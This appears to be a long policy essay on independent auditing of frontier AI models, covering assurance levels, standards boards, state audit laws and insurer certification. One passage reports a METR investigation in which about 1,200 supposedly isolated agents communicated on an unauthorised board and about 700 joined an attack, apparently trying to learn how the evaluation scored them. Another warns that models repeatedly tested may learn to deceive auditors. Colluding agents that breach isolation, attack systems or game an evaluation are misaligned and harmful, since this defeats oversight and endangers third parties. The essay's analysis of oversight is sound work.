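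Bias could still affect the choice of procedures. A developer could order only easy tests and truthfully publish the findings. ISRS 4400 doesn't require the practitioner to be independent, although a law, an ethics code or the contract may. The report must disclose whether any independence requirement applied. It would be better to keep the independence rules for AI evaluation anyway, because readers may not notice the difference between an evaluator who reports a low score and one who calls the model safe.

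### Checking a developer's claims

Another modest option is to check specific claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims about important capabilities and protections. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents these assessments as additional evidence for such claims.

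Checking a developer's claim works well when the claim is precise. If a developer states that its filter blocked 98% of a set of 5,000 dangerous requests, an evaluator can send the same requests and count how many are blocked. But the developer decides which claims to make and how precise to make them. Cotra complains that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions.

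Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and mainly reports on a particular system. They recommend Level 1, which they consider the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI generally. They recommend that the leading developers aim to reach Level 2 soon, where the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

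These levels mostly concern the strength of the evidence. A Level 4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had met its own threshold, even if the threshold was far too high. The levels would still help by stopping a developer from presenting a quick test as a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

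### An investigation without a pass mark

Cotra thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort verifying developers' claims and more producing new evidence. One of her examples is METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she worked on. METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

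METR didn't need a threshold for any of this, because it was explaining what had happened, not judging whether OpenAI had passed. It published an appendix on its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader would interpret the report about as well as she does. She argues that this openness also makes it easier to judge the evaluators and harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

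The investigators still had to decide which questions to pursue and how to interpret the agents' reasoning, so an investigation can be biased too. Buck separates generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. If one group published the agents' messages and another interpreted them, a third could challenge the interpretation without repeating the investigation.

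### Who acts on the findings?

A report that gives findings without a verdict leaves the developer to decide whether they are serious, and the developer has an interest in deciding that they aren't. A narrow report can also make a company look more closely supervised than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but is apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

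Developers' record of responding to outside evaluations isn't encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

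The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. Casper and his co-authors counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding, but a developer might fix a problem without saying who found it. A company might also respond by revising a report rather than fixing a model. In May, for instance, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, and it wrote the second expecting Anthropic to change the report.

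The Belfer Center figures also cover outside evaluations whether or not the evaluator gave a verdict, so they don't show that verdicts would have made companies respond more often. A verdict has little force if the evaluator can't compel the developer to act on it. It may even be easier to dismiss than a plain finding, such as a report that 700 agents joined an attack, because the developer can call the verdict's threshold arbitrary.

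Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Some of this could start without agreed criteria. A law could require developers to respond publicly to each adverse finding within, say, 60 days and explain why they did or didn't act. A developer could still reply that a score of 52 on a virus test doesn't worry it, but its customers, its regulators and rival evaluators could read the reply.

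## Who should write the criteria for AI audits?

An evaluator can report facts without accepted criteria, but a pass or fail judgment requires criteria. An independent board, a state government, a certification business, or the developers acting together could write them.

These candidates would write different kinds of rules. In the US, state boards license accountants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies and inspects the firms that audit them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules, including the American counterpart of IAS 2. An auditor who held a valid licence and followed every PCAOB rule would still need FASB's rules to work out what a warehouse of chairs was worth. Most proposals for AI would create something like a licensing board or the PCAOB, but few would clearly create an equivalent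 of FASB.

### A permanent standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue for a permanent, independent body to write and keep revising standards for AI audits. They think the present approach is harmful as well as inadequate. Developers, academics and governments all publish their own standards, and nobody has the authority to declare one obsolete, so it is unclear what good practice is. Companies that check themselves can end up "safety-washing", or appearing careful when they are not. A numerical limit on risk encourages companies to get as close to it as they can. A developer that repeatedly tests its models against a simple audit may train them to pass it, perhaps by deceiving the tester, and its staff may become complacent.

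The last two are warnings, not findings. The complaint about limits is also weaker than it looks. In Gujarat, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit for dust, but the limit made the false reports stand out. If a factory really had cut its dust to just under the limit, that would have been an improvement.

Manheim and colleagues want the board to work from broad principles, such as openness about training data, and to add detailed guidelines that it can change quickly, much as FASB issues guidance when new accounting questions come up. Auditors would examine both the finished product and how a company trains and manages its models. Some uses would get stricter checks, so a model that designs dental implants, for example, should face higher standards than one that designs car parts.

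Manheim and colleagues give two answers about who should set thresholds. They say that an audit should establish facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to decide what is acceptable, just as an accountant who finds that a company is insolvent hasn't "failed" it. But they also say that standard-setters should define tests that models must pass, and that development or release should stop if a model fails. Under the second answer, the board would write all of the criteria, including the threshold.

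Manheim and colleagues leave the board's structure, funding and powers to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies. That is sensible for academics who want the idea adopted, but it postpones the decisions that would determine whether the board was independent. If developers funded the board and held most of its seats, it could produce the industry-led standards that Manheim and colleagues oppose.

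### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or remove their accreditation if they broke the rules. The government would have final approval of its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government department and so compete for the few people with the right skills.

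The proposal is a good answer to companies that shop around for a friendly auditor. When X replaced FTI with BDO, BDO dropped the readability tests that FTI had used. An overseer could have asked why, and could have hired a third firm to repeat the audit with the same access, an inspection method Brundage and colleagues suggest.

But the PCAOB can inspect audits of company accounts partly because the auditors all follow accounting rules written by somebody else. Without such rules, an AI overseer could still punish an evaluator for inventing a score or skipping a promised test. But if an evaluator gave a model one attempt at each question and the inspector would have given it ten, the overseer would have no rule to cite until somebody wrote one. Brundage and colleagues want the body to define their AI Assurance Levels more rigorously, but that wouldn't settle how much danger is acceptable.

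### California and Virginia

A state has a better claim than a private body to decide how much risk the public should accept, and it can enforce its decision. Two states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, in addition to the Illinois law that requires audits.

| Law | Is it in force? | Who writes the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027; the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to do its part | Auditors propose their own, and the agency decides which auditors qualify |
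| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; the register opens by 1 January 2029 | Nobody new; auditors use recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist |
| Virginia HB 797 | Since 1 July 2026 | Nobody yet; the law orders a study |

SB 813 would originally have had California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, according to the bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model harmed someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators later replaced this plan with a state commission that would write the standards itself.

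*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the others would have included an academic, an accountant and a workers' representative. The commission was to write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that did substantially better. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the idea because a standing body can update technical rules, whereas rules written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect.

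The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about AI in healthcare, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, the technology industry group that also criticised the Illinois bill, warned that different states' standards could conflict. Both groups had also signed a letter against AB 1405, in which they complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. These positions are consistent if national or international bodies will write the standards, but otherwise they leave auditors with no standards to use.

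The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides how to choose among applicants, and it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

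The working groups will help to identify standards, but the agency's own criteria are for judging auditors, not models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, describes the California laws as creating industry standards, but the text of SB 813 doesn't go that far. The state's main role will be to approve the people who write the criteria. Developers don't have to hire those people, because the law says that nobody needs an audit from a designated organisation to release a model in California.

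AB 1405 covers a narrower kind of audit, which checks whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must tell the state which standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be none for dangerous capabilities.

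The independence rules in AB 1405 are stronger. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control, assessment or other subject matter that it materially designed for the client. This would probably stop a consultancy from writing a developer's threshold and then auditing the developer against it. The Illinois law doesn't clearly prevent this. AB 1405 probably wouldn't affect an evaluator that applies its own test to every developer, since it didn't design the test for any one of them.

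Virginia's HB 797 shrank in a similar way. The original bill would have had a state agency license verification organisations, with help from an advisory board (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that mandatory verification would add complexity without clear evidence that it improved safety. Under the version that became law, the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science only has to study existing standards, testing methods, other states' practices and the cost of a scheme. It has to look at licensing only if it first recommends a framework for verification organisations. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, a companion law with the same wording, set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as its supporters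 hope.

Legislators in both states considered licensing or writing standards for AI, but chose weaker measures. Lobbying may partly explain this, but the Chamber of Commerce also raised a real difficulty about expertise. A legislature can decide that a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is acceptable, but it can't easily work out which test score corresponds to that chance.

### A certificate from an insurer

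The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, recently announced a joint offering with a company called AIUC. According to Desai, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under a standard called AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm uses the AICPA's published criteria to assess and report on a technology company's controls for protecting customer data. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

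AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wrote the AIUC-1 standard, gains from every company that adopts it, and also sells insurance for AI agents. Assurance firms earn fees for the audits, and the AICPA's members gain new work. Desai discloses that her firm, Schellman, provides the kind of accredited AI assurance she writes about.

An insurer has a financial reason to write a good standard, which other certifiers lack. If AIUC certifies an unreliable agent and then insures it, AIUC may have to pay for the damage. Over time, the insurance claims it receives would also show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, much as defaults test a rating agency's predictions.

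The income from certificates encourages AIUC to loosen its standard, because an easier one attracts more customers. The insurance keeps AIUC strict only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself instead of passing them to other insurers, and only for harms its policies cover. An agent that promises customers the wrong refunds will produce plenty of small claims, while one that helps someone start an epidemic might produce none for years, and then more than any insurer could pay.

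Brundage and colleagues, who included two AIUC employees, similarly think insurance can do more about the everyday risks of deploying and using AI than about the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. AIUC-1 could therefore become the accepted standard for customer service agents without helping anyone decide whether the underlying model can provide dangerous information about viruses.

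### The developers together

Developers know their own models best. They already hold the results of dangerous tests that few outsiders could store safely, and they could agree on a common method without waiting for a law. A common threshold would also prevent any developer from gaining an advantage by quietly loosening its own.

Their industry body has not gone that far. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outsiders: confirm the developer's own tests, test its safety claims by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It calls for rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and good security. It also advises, for example, that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests should concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, and that reviewers should ask whether a hacking exercise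 measures real attacking ability or just skill at puzzles.

The guidance leaves the developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. It sets no threshold or required method, and lists standard methods, levels of access, accreditation and funding as work still to do. The Forum says it is describing its members' practices, which often differ, and not prescribing standards. It also acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

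If the Forum did write criteria, outsiders would have good reason to distrust them. Manheim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a business to set the standards it is audited against, and they worry that the Forum could let the industry keep control of the standards. Rivals might object to a rule that favoured one of them, but they would all save money under a lenient one. The companies have nevertheless agreed under the White House accord to develop standards together, so for now they may be the most likely to write the criteria.

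### Experts with something to gain

Every candidate would have to recruit from much the same small group of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including Brundage. Six worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and another worked for Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Not every author endorsed every claim, and their experience is a good reason to listen to them. But evaluators may sincerely believe their own methods are best, and they would get more work if the law required more evaluation.

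Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the overseer's board. They also want the overseer to have several sources of funding and public rules on conflicts of interest, and they would let several governments appoint and remove board members. Manheim and colleagues want an open process that includes regulators and people whom AI systems have harmed. They point out that people who don't depend on developers can press for openness where an auditor negotiating a contract can't.

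Outsiders on a board may still defer to the experts, because they can't tell whether ten attempts at a question is a fair test. It would help to give them a question they can answer. Experts could estimate how likely a model with a given score is to help someone cause a disaster, and people accountable to the public could decide how likely is too likely. Manheim and colleagues suggest a similar division for copyrighted material, in which an auditor establishes whether a developer trained on it and lawmakers decide whether that is allowed. The experts' estimate could still be biased, but their own tolerance for risk would no longer be hidden in it.

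### Too early or too late

A standard written too early can make a bad test compulsory. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't act as an agent, so no developer's internal audit had tested for that ability. A standard fixed in 2022 would probably have left it out too, and auditors might have kept certifying models against a list that lacked the most important item.

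In 2024, Anthropic was cautious for this reason. The Assembly committee quotes the company as saying that the appropriate standards weren't obvious, and that the way to find out was to build a trial system and learn from it. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with the power to block a release.

Waiting also carries risks, because audits will go ahead whether or not criteria exist. Companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The Illinois requirements start in January 2028, when California's rules for choosing auditors are also due. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If nobody has written criteria by then, audits may rely on the developers' own definitions, as audits in Europe relied on the platforms'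 definitions.

The damage from a weak early standard depends partly on what a company gets for meeting it. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have helped protect a developer in court, so a poor test could have left victims without compensation. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A legislature can therefore publish a first standard it expects to be weak, as long as it doesn't promise legal protection to everyone who passes.

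As a stopgap until an overseer exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, insurers and donors pay for independent reports, at least every quarter, on the quality of AI audits. Among other things, these would cover whether an audit report gives enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement between auditors is close to the IAASB's test of reliability, and researchers could start measuring it now. If five evaluators agreed closely when they used one method and disagreed widely when they used another, a standard-setter would have a reason to adopt the first. Because all five could still be wrong, it would also need other evidence that the method was right.

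### Standards that keep up with the models

AI models change much faster than most standards. Manheim and colleagues note that within a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images as well as text. After an audit, a company can change what a model can do by giving it new tools or extra training, or someone else can release software that makes the model more dangerous.

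The AICPA and AIUC deal with this by retesting every quarter, which catches changes in the agent but not weaknesses in the test. California's agency will have to review its requirements "regularly". An earlier draft required a review at least once a year, but the Assembly committee relaxed this so that the planned commission wouldn't be constantly reviewing its own work. Anthropic, by comparison, issued five versions of its safety policy in six months.

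Manheim and colleagues favour lasting principles combined with detailed practices that can change, as do Brundage and colleagues. A principle such as "test the model as a determined attacker would" might last through several generations of models, while the guidance on attempts and tools changed every few months. Manheim and colleagues cite research that auditors do better work under principles than under detailed rules. But someone has to fill in the details. European platforms had a duty to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, and Meta itself turned that into 72 hours. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards can be so rigid that they lead to box-ticking, or so flexible that companies can shop for favourable opinions.

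A board that revised its guidance often would avoid leaving the details to developers, but each revision would give them another chance to lobby. Frequent revisions would also make a model's scores harder to compare over time. As a compromise, the board could take public comment for a month before each change, as the European Union requires when a rating agency changes its method. A month is short enough even for AI. For a while after each change, evaluators could also report results under both the old and the new criteria, so that readers could tell whether the model had become safer or the test had become easier.
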